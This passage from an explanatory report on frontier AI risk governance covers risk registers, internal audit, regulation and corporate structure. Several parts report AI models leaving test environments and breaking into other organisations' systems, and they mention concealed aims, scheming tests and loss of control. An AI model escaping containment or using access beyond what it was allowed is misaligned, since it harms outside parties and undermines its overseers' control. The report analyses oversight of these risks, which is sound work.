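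*Marginal Risk is BS*, a blog post, dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse and compares developers to laboratories that might start a pandemic. In its example, a careless laboratory has a 1% chance of starting one each month, or about 11% a year. A second laboratory like it would raise the total to about 21%, so the first is no excuse for the second. The comparison works well for models that might escape or malfunction, but less well for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download an equally capable one. A company could then reasonably spend less on guarding its own. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code appears to permit this comparison with open models for security, but find it less clear whether the Code permits it for other safeguards.

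Relative standards can also push safety upwards. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But the competitor clauses allow a company to use the least careful developer as its standard. A court might not accept other developers' conduct as an excuse. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without its share, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

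GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to a minimum level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Such a minimum limits how far competition can lower a company's standards, although the company can still rewrite its policy.

### Who can consent for the public?

A company can accept its own losses because its owners chose to invest in it. Its customers at least agreed to a contract, though few of them read it. The patients in the hospital example neither invested nor agreed to a contract. When the chief executive signs the acceptance note, she commits the company to bear its losses, but the patients have not authorized her to accept the risk of injury for them.

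Some industries use consent as one standard for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It works for a patient considering an operation, but a frontier developer cannot ask everyone its model might harm, and one refusal would block a release if everybody had to agree. Even if the model's benefits outweigh its dangers, a large benefit to some people does not amount to permission from others. Koessler and colleagues note that limits based on total harm and benefit can neglect fairness and rights. Regulators sometimes correct for this. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are at risk.

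Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide on the public's behalf. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, because a company keeps the revenue from a release while outsiders bear much of the harm. A regulator can consult the public before it chooses a number, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in the 1980s. It can also apply one limit to every developer, so none could use a rival's lower standard as an excuse. But a regulator's authority ends at the border, while a model can harm people anywhere. Patients in Kenya would not have consented to an American limit. This is a reason to seek international agreement on at least the largest risks.

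The case for letting companies set the standard first is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Developers know their models best, and they can revise a poor threshold in weeks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier hope that governments with enough political will would treat voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation. Without that will, those practices might be the best anyone could get. But the freedom to revise thresholds also lets a company loosen one when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause showed.

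Immature knowledge is a stronger argument against detailed rules about safeguards than against a limit on risk. A regulator that mandated a particular classifier could lock in a method that soon became obsolete. A regulator that set only a maximum probability for a given number of deaths would let developers find the cheapest way to comply. It would still have to check their estimates, which takes expertise, and might need to make its own. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally define the limits, and that companies should do so in the meantime. A company that sets its own limit could publish it before a release so that people who would bear the risk can object.

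## Who reviews the register, and does such review work?

People outside a company can object only to what the company publishes. Someone inside has to check that the register's entries are true, and the person who wrote an entry is badly placed to do that. The fictional coding agent's risk owner, for example, is the vice-president for agent products, who presumably also has sales targets that could conflict with reporting the risk accurately. Many companies therefore divide the work among three groups, which risk managers call the three lines of defence.

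*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would belong to each line at an AI company. The first line is everyone who builds and sells the product, from research leads up to executives. They manage the risks they create. The second line is a risk function, usually with legal and compliance staff, which gives the product teams expert help and challenges their judgements. The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that checks the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

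The board needs internal audit as a separate source of information because most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the chief risk officer tells the board how high a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate. Campos and colleagues add that the chief risk officer should not own any of the risks, because nobody would then be there to challenge the officer's decisions about them.

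### One disputed entry

In this fictional example, the developer plans to release a new version of its coding agent on Friday. Under the register, the safeguards must stop at least 75% of simulated attack campaigns. An engineer runs 200 campaigns, and the safeguards stop 140 of them, or 70%. He records a residual risk of 1.2% a year, which is above the 1% tolerance.

The vice-president disagrees. In 20 of the 60 successful campaigns, the attackers relied on a file-sharing tool that the new version no longer has. If she leaves those campaigns out, the safeguards stopped 140 of 180, or 78%, and the residual risk is about 0.9%.

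The risk function checks her argument and finds that customers on older contracts, who account for about half the agent's use, will keep the tool until spring, so it puts back ten of the 20 campaigns. The safeguards now stop 140 of 190, or 74%, which leaves a residual risk of about 1.05%. The chief risk officer refuses to approve the release and sends the dispute to the chief executive, who can delay the release, withdraw the tool from everybody or sign an exception.

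The internal auditors ask whether anyone wrote down before the test which campaigns would count. This interests them more than whether the right figure is 74% or 78%, since with so few campaigns the usual margin of error covers both. Nobody had written it down, and the auditors find that the product team gave similar reasons for dropping campaigns before two earlier releases, each time lifting a result from just below the threshold to just above it. They report this to the board's risk committee, which would not have learned it from the register.

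| Person | What they can do | Can they stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Record the result; take it to internal audit if managers ignore it | No |
| Vice-president | Delay her own product | Yes, but she has reasons not to |
| Chief risk officer | Refuse approval; send the dispute upwards | Only if company rules make approval compulsory |
| Chief executive | Delay the release or sign an exception | Yes |
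| Chief audit executive | Tell the board that the test method is unsound | No |
| Board committee | Order a delay; demand a new test method | Yes, if the board has given it that power |

It makes sense that the auditors cannot stop the release, because if they approved or blocked products, they would later have to audit their own decisions. But before Friday, they still need to reach someone who can stop it.

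Letting engineers report directly to internal audit is also useful. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have an incentive to pass on good news and filter out the rest. If four managers stand between an engineer and the board, and each passes on a worrying result 80% of the time, only 41% of such results reach the board. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because it does not report to the managers they are complaining about.

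### What the developers have disclosed

Developers have described parts of this structure, mostly in their safety frameworks.

| Developer | Who advises or reviews | Who decides | At board level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Two executives approve each Risk Report | The board; a separate trust elects some of its members |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release |
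| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | The councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | Alphabet's board and its audit committee |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Meta's board and its audit and risk committee |

OpenAI has disclosed the clearest power to stop a release over management's objections. It said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a model's release until its concerns were addressed. Anthropic comes closer to combining roles that Campos and colleagues would separate. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer also made the final decisions about capabilities and safeguards with the chief executive.

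In a later revision of his 2023 paper, Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function. He cautions that they might have had such structures without disclosing them, and his examples date from 2024 or earlier. The large technology companies did have internal auditors, who often neglected AI's risks to society. Schuett therefore advised the large companies to extend their internal audits to AI and the smaller laboratories to set up an internal audit function.

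Anthropic's move to the stock market may narrow this gap. Campos and colleagues note that listed American companies must have an audit committee, and that some exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, also require internal audit. But the law on audit committees is mainly about honest accounting, so a committee of former finance directors could meet every listing rule without being able to tell whether the coding agent's test was sound.

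Developers also hire outsiders, but for narrow tasks. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception, Irregular tests their hacking ability, and other firms certify information security. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, report little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. A board could therefore receive several favourable reports about a model without learning that the company had skipped one of its own approval steps.

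AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends using internal and external auditors together, partly because they tend to have different skills. The internal team knows where to look, and outsiders risk less by reporting what they find. A company can also appoint a chief audit executive and hire specialists for technical work. Gomez and colleagues think this arrangement makes it easier to give people different levels of access to secrets. For example, an outside specialist might study a model in a secure room for two days, while only permanent staff can read the code that protects its weights.

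### What should reopen an entry

Campos and colleagues want the register kept continuously up to date. In practice, an owner needs scheduled reviews to catch slow changes and reviews triggered by specific events to catch sudden ones.

| Trigger | Example | What the owner reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| New capability result | The agent passes a hacking test it used to fail | Inherent risk |
| Failed safeguard | A classifier was switched off for some customers | Residual risk, including for the months already past |
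| Change in access | Engineers connect the agent to the internet, or the company publishes its weights | Inherent risk and every safeguard that assumed the old access |
| Incident | A model enters someone's system without permission, here or at a rival | The scenario, and other entries that rely on the same safeguard |

If an owner reviews an entry every three months and a safeguard fails on a random day, the next review is about six weeks away on average, and at most three months. An event that triggers an earlier review removes this delay only if someone notices the event. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers would have lasted through at least three quarterly reviews if each owner had only confirmed that the classifiers existed. The owner should check that the safeguard is running, perhaps by sending a harmless test request that it ought to block.

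Developers also need a trigger for checking capability during training. Campos and colleagues propose that developers repeat their tests at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. If tests were repeated at each doubling, a training run that grew from 1 unit of effective computing power to 16 would need four more rounds of tests after the first.

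Evidence also goes out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. An audit of the model, such as a check on its jailbreak tests, loses value quickly because attackers invent new methods. An audit of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logs, stays useful longer, and an audit of who may approve a release stays useful longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore miss two or three releases between visits, which might be fine for the board's procedures but not for the coding agent's classifiers.

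### Risks that arise before release

Some of the most serious risk register entries in 2026 would have concerned models not yet on sale. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the environments built for them. Some of these events led to the pauses in training described earlier.

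A company that opens a register entry only when preparing a release would have had nowhere to record this risk. The vice-president for agent products would also have been the wrong owner, since she does not run the tests. The people harmed had no connection to the experiment.

The incidents also show that testing can create risk, which the register's usual categories miss because they treat testing as a way to measure risk. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers give it powerful tools and ask it to attack things. The better they do this, the more damage the model can cause if the test environment fails to contain it. Testing therefore needs its own entry in the register, with the head of evaluations as owner. The KRI could be how often models try to leave the environment, and the KCI how often the containment stops them. If models try in one run out of 1,000 and the containment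 stops 99% of attempts, a company that performs 100,000 runs a year should expect about one escape a year.

The register needs an entry for the company's internal use of its models. Gomez and colleagues find that outside assurance of frontier developers mostly does not cover internal use before release, so for now the company's own staff must do much of the checking.

### What the law requires and what companies have promised

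American states have passed binding rules, while the federal government has relied on promises. The European Union has a voluntary code attached to a binding law.

| Measure | Status | Start | What it says about review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | Review the published safety framework every year; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | 1 January 2027 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |
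| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Law applies from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assign responsibility for each part of risk management; update assessments when the facts change |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

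SB 53 comes closest to requiring a register with review dates. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, and developers must send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

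California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer, an incident must involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test and injured nobody, the incident might not qualify. A developer should therefore not use the legal definition to decide when to reopen a register entry.

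Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers, which could help the public check whether a company follows its framework. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether the auditors test the safeguards or only confirm that the company has the right documents.

The eighth commitment of the EU Code sets out roles that closely resemble the three lines, covering oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must allocate and document responsibility for assessing its own risk management, and that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The signatory may choose whether insiders or outsiders do the assessing. It must also review its framework at least once a year and update its report on a model when there is reason to think that the grounds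 for accepting the risk no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

A company does not have to sign the Code, but it must still comply with the EU's AI Act and would need another way to show that it does. Signing is therefore less voluntary than signing the White House Accord, which no statute backs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the approach corporate self-policing. The companies agreed to four layers of protection. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team ensures that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside, and an independent committee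 of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord covers training, which is when the 2026 testing incidents arose. It also says that models should not break into technical systems in unintended ways. But its layers do not match the three lines exactly. The internal team both checks the controls and ensures that faults are repaired, so it is more like a risk function than internal audit. A company could satisfy that layer with a team that reports to the chief executive, which would leave the board heavily dependent on the outside auditor for independent information.

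The auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If the coding agent's developer intended its safeguards to stop 50% of attack campaigns and they stopped 52%, the safeguards would pass, even though the residual risk would be about 1.9% a year. The accord sets no risk tolerance. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks.

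On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies agreed only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. The auditors could start work a month before there are standards to audit against. That may do no harm if they help to write good standards, but an auditor who does so should not be the only person who later judges them.

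### Evidence from banks and auditors

All these rules rest on the assumption that review makes companies safer, but there is little evidence that the three lines model does. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he quotes Power, Ashby and Palermo, who wrote in 2013 that it was "not based on any clear evidence". The model is still popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

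There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit. Some studies link it to stronger controls and better fraud detection. Another surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared units that the auditors had visited with units they had not. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. This is weak support because the study measured managers' perceptions, which an audit could change without reducing the risk itself.

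Ellul and Yerramilli offer stronger evidence in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. The index took account of whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

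They then compared the index with tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

The study cannot prove that risk officers caused the difference, since nobody assigned them to banks at random. A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and refuse to make reckless loans, without the officer causing that caution. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which controls for constant differences between banks, but not for a change of culture that affects the officer's pay and the bank's lending in the same year.

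The result applies only partly to frontier AI. Banks make thousands of loans, so a risk officer can learn within a few years which judgements were wrong, while a developer may not learn that it misjudged a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. Share prices also measure losses to investors, not to depositors or taxpayers. Evidence that strong risk functions protected those groups would be more relevant to the coding agent's register, but the study did not test this directly.

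The contents of the index are still informative because it measured the standing of the people who reviewed risks rather than the completeness of their paperwork. A director applying it to a frontier developer could ask whether the chief risk officer is as senior as the head of product, and whether anyone on the safety committee could follow an argument about jailbreak tests.

### Boeing's board

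Boeing shows what can happen when a company's risk process does not cover its main danger. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under Delaware law, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings.

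In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims against the directors go ahead. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to it. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. After the first crash, the complaint said, the board treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

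The case is good evidence of what a board should not leave out, but weak evidence that board review prevents accidents. It concerns one company, and nobody knows whether a safety committee would have caught the faulty flight-control software. Regulators had certified the aircraft, but certification did not excuse the directors from setting up their own oversight. This suggests that an AI developer's board also needs its own oversight, even if the developer's models pass every outside test.

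Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have the same duty. A company that warns of catastrophe in its own prospectus would struggle to argue that model safety is not a central risk. But directors who receive regular reports and then make a bad decision in good faith will usually win if they are sued. The law therefore gives a board a strong reason to put the register on its agenda but a much weaker reason to read it critically. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people who were hurt.

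### The illusion of control

Several researchers think that a register can make matters worse. Power, in *The Risk Management of Nothing* (2009), argues that before the 2008 crisis, enterprise risk management had come to resemble accountancy. Companies could show an auditor a trail of completed steps, but the method poorly represented how one institution's failure would spread to others. Drummond, in *MIS and Illusions of Control* (2011), argues that risk registers can give managers a false sense of control, since a danger with a number and an owner looks as if someone has dealt with it. Budzier, replying to her in *The Risk of Risk Registers* (2011), says that managing risk means managing the discussion rather than the tools.

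Critics of the three lines make a related complaint, which Schuett quotes: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". An engineer may worry less about a doubtful result because the risk function will check it, while the risk function assumes the engineer would have spoken up. Staff who challenge product teams may also know less about the technology than those teams do, and see only what the teams choose to show them.

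These criticisms apply especially to frontier AI. Power's point about connections is relevant because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Drummond's applies to entries whose percentages come from experts' guesses, because a figure such as 0.8% looks far more certain than it is. The 2026 testing incidents are another example, since a register that fully covered only released products would have looked thorough but omitted the tests.

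Schuett replies that the faults lie in how companies apply the three lines model, and that developers should ask how to use it well instead of whether it works. That is sensible advice for a manager, but it makes the model almost impossible to refute, because supporters can credit it for a company's successes and blame any failure on poor implementation.

A better reply is that the critics' own remedy needs something like a register. Budzier wants people to talk about risk, and the dispute over the coding agent began because an engineer had written down a figure that the vice-president could contest. Without that entry, she could have released the new version without any argument. AI Frontiers describes risk owners in a financial firm meeting regularly as a committee to discuss new threats. In such a meeting, the owner of the cyber entry could learn that the biology team relies on the same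 classifier, which neither would see from their own row.

Campos and colleagues accept that risk processes can become "purely performative" and propose independent audits as the remedy, but audits can become performative too. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can spot bad practice. He also suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents, which would make it harder for a company to satisfy them with paperwork alone.

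A board can check for itself whether the register gives it an illusion of control. It could ask how many releases the company changed or delayed in the past year because of an entry, and how many of the year's incidents were in the register before they happened. If the register had described only three of ten incidents, the board would know that the register mostly records what people already expect, however neat the entries are. Neither figure is hard to collect, and a company could publish both without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

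## Where do commercial objectives and safety mandates diverge?

A risk register can pass every review and still lead a company to a decision that is bad for the public, because reviewers normally check the entries against the company's own objectives. If those objectives are mostly commercial, an accurate entry will record mostly commercial losses. ISO's definition of risk permits this, whereas Guide 51 counts harm to people regardless of the company's objectives.

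The table rates the impact of five events on an imaginary frontier developer and on the public, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The ratings are invented.

| Event | Effect on the firm | Firm's rating | Effect on the public | Public's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late release | Loses $2 billion in profit, and perhaps its lead | 4 | People wait for a better tool | 1 |
| A customer uses the model to attack hospitals | Bad press, and lawsuits it expects to win | 2 | Patients are injured | 4 |
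| Theft of model weights | Rivals may learn its methods | 3 | Thieves can run the model without safeguards | 4 |
| A major client leaves | Loses a twentieth of its revenue | 3 | Almost none, since the client buys from a rival | 1 |
| Loss of control of a model | Bankruptcy | 5 | Could far exceed everything the firm owns | 5 |

A developer that used only the firm's ratings would worry more about a late release than about an attack on hospitals. Its commercial worries would be reasonable. For example, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that this revenue was $33.2 billion, so those five customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each.

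The ratings for theft depend on who steals the model. A rival that sells a cheap copy hurts the firm more than the public, while criminals who use the model secretly may cause the firm no loss that it notices. Loss of control gets a 5 in both columns, but the firm's and the public's losses differ more here than anywhere else in the table, because the firm can lose only what it has and the public could lose far more.

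### Release now or wait?

Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend a few months improving its safeguards. Waiting would cost the developer $2 billion in profit but cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of harm, and the courts would hold the developer liable, but it could pay at most $50 billion.

Waiting reduces the firm's expected losses by 0.5% × $50 billion, or $0.25 billion. That is much less than the $2 billion in profit it would lose by waiting, so it releases the model. Waiting reduces the public's expected losses by 0.5% × $1,000 billion, or $5 billion. After subtracting the firm's lost profit, waiting leaves everybody together $3 billion better off, so the firm should wait. The answer would change only if customers lost more than $3 billion by not having the model during those months.

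The managers in this example know the true probabilities and calculate correctly. The economist Steven Shavell analysed their situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court might order. Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care, because it compares the cost of care only with what it can lose. It also has too much reason to take up dangerous activities and too little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave with the victims.

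The developer waits if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (what the firm stands to lose) > (cost of waiting).

If a safety measure costs $2 billion and lowers the probability of a loss by 0.5 percentage points, the developer must stand to lose more than $400 billion for the measure to be worth its cost. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | What waiting saves the firm | Decision |
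|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.25 billion | Release |
| The courts blame only the criminals who used the model | Nothing | Release |
| The firm is liable only if it fails to wait | $0.5 billion | Release |
| The firm can pay $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Wait |
| The owners would lose a company worth $600 billion | $3 billion | Wait |

The first row assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays no matter how careful it was. The third row assumes a negligence rule, under which a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Under that rule, waiting removes the whole 1% chance of paying $50 billion, rather than half of that chance. A negligence rule can therefore lead a somewhat poorer firm to wait. Here the firm would wait if it could pay more than $200 billion.

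Anthropic's resources fall between the two limits. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 and later raised $26 billion from a private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It expected about $79.4 billion more from its public offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With that total, about $237 billion, the imaginary firm would wait under a negligence rule but release under strict liability. Victims might not receive the full amount, because Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

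The owners of a valuable company can lose much more than the company could pay out. Moran puts Anthropic's value at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. If a catastrophe would wipe that out, waiting would save the owners an expected $10 billion, more than it would save the public in the example. This is a strong argument that a high share price encourages care, but it assumes that people would trace the catastrophe to the company and that investors would then abandon it.

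The commercial case for safety fails for the worst outcomes. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". That possibility therefore gives investors no financial reason to prefer one over the other, or to prefer a careful developer over a careless one.

### Conflicts that developers have already met

Besides liability, developers' commercial objectives and safety mandates conflict over speed, agents, automated research, privacy and disclosure. There is some evidence of each conflict in their decisions or public statements.

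On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of its models for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times. But thezvi reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The delay Anthropic announced eleven days after the listing fits Amodei's promise better than it fits the prospectus.

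Commercial and safety objectives conflict more sharply over automated AI research. thezvi describes this research as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. But success would cross the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company said in November it had met. The same result could therefore meet the research director's commercial target and require the risk owner to reopen an entry in the risk register. If the director's bonus depends on that target, someone else should decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

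Selling more capable agents increases both revenue and risk. Anthropic charges most customers by usage and, Financial Express reports, expects that to continue. An agent that spends a night working through a company's e-mail and databases brings in more revenue than a chatbot that answers one question, but it can also do more damage. OpenAI faced this conflict with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model over safety concerns.

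Customer privacy can conflict with monitoring. A developer that stores conversations can look for attacks spread over many sessions, but a hospital or law firm may want its supplier to store nothing. Anthropic discusses data retention for its Fable model in the prospectus, and thezvi lists retention among the reasons the company struggled in the third quarter. He also blames weak models, so it is unclear how many customers left over privacy. A developer should still record lost sales and missed attacks as separate risks, because privacy and security teams each tend to see only one of them.

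Disclosure creates a conflict between a company's lawyers and almost everyone else. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A register entry that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could help the plaintiffs prove knowledge. But if a company sells shares, investors can sue it for hiding a serious risk. The safest wording against both kinds of lawsuit is probably a long list of risks without probabilities, like the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus.

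### When safety pays

Developers often argue that their commercial and safety objectives mostly agree. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that these qualities are also needed to avoid disaster. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls AI capability and safety "mutually reinforcing", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

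Safety work can plausibly also help a developer commercially. A bank will not connect an agent to its payment system if the agent sometimes ignores instructions, so research that makes agents obey their limits also opens a market. A developer that knows why its model fails can fix it sooner. In the hospital example, the stronger checks on new accounts would also keep out customers who pay with stolen cards.

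Incidents can also be expensive. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Trust matters especially to a developer with a few very large customers. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company like Anthropic $100 million in profit and lowers by ten percentage points the chance of an incident that would drive away two of its five largest clients. Those two clients would together pay about $3.3 billion over nine months, so the testing protects an expected $330 million of revenue. The company gains if more than about 30% of that revenue is profit.

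Events in 2026 give this argument only mixed support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but thezvi says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, mainly because of the quality of Anthropic's models. Customers seem to have cared more about model quality than about the attack. However, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in the same quarter, which complicates the comparison.

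Anthropic's share offering is also hard to interpret. The company warned investors that its governance might lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. Investors nevertheless paid $83 a share, above the announced range of $70 to $78. They may think a safety mandate makes Anthropic more valuable, or they may expect the mandate to cost them very little.

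The case that commercial objectives and safety mandates converge is strongest when the harm falls on a customer who notices it quickly, can trace it to the model and can buy from someone else. Examples include an agent that deletes files, a leak of confidential data and a chatbot that gives a bank's clients wrong answers. The two partly converge on preventing the theft of weights, because the developer wants to protect its own investment, but it has no commercial reason to spend more on security than the model is worth to it.

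Customer demand does not encourage developers to prevent misuse when the paying customer wants the harm and somebody else suffers it. A criminal group is unlikely to switch to a developer with better safeguards. Customers also have no reason to reject a model that conceals its aims until it acts on them, and during training there may be no customers to demand safety. Customer demand is least effective against very rare catastrophes, because buyers cannot learn which developer is careful by comparing records that contain no catastrophes.

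AI developers also share a reputation. If one careless developer causes an accident that turns the public against AI, careful developers lose customers too. Each company therefore gets only part of the commercial benefit of its own care. This gives the industry a reason to adopt common standards, though each member also has a reason to let the others pay for them.

### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

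When safety is not profitable, a safety mandate needs a basis other than profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which Delaware allows to pursue a public purpose as well as earn money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company, and the company's stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

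The duty does not specify how much weight each interest gets. In the release example, directors could lawfully wait and give up $2 billion to protect outsiders, but they could probably also lawfully release the model. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A director could defend the release in court by arguing that customers needed the model and that the extra risk was only half a percentage point.

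Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and Anthropic's listing has made this much easier. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. The Tech Portal values Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so 2% would have cost roughly $22 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. An advocacy group could afford that, and a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic is too cautious could sue under the same provision.

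The directors do not owe this duty to the hospital patients, who could enforce it only if they also bought shares. Anthropic admits in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's. The form is therefore best understood as permission to weigh other interests against profit. It removes a legal excuse for putting profit first but does not stop directors from doing so.

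### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide some of the missing accountability. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so a profitable release should not tempt them as it might an executive.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the prospectus denies them authority over strategy and daily management. If they wanted to stop Friday's release of the coding agent, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. The Trust is better suited to changing a company's direction over a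 year than to settling a dispute about one test.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in October as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. A fifth seat was empty. thezvi calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism seems fair, because none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic could partly answer it by giving the fifth seat to someone who is.

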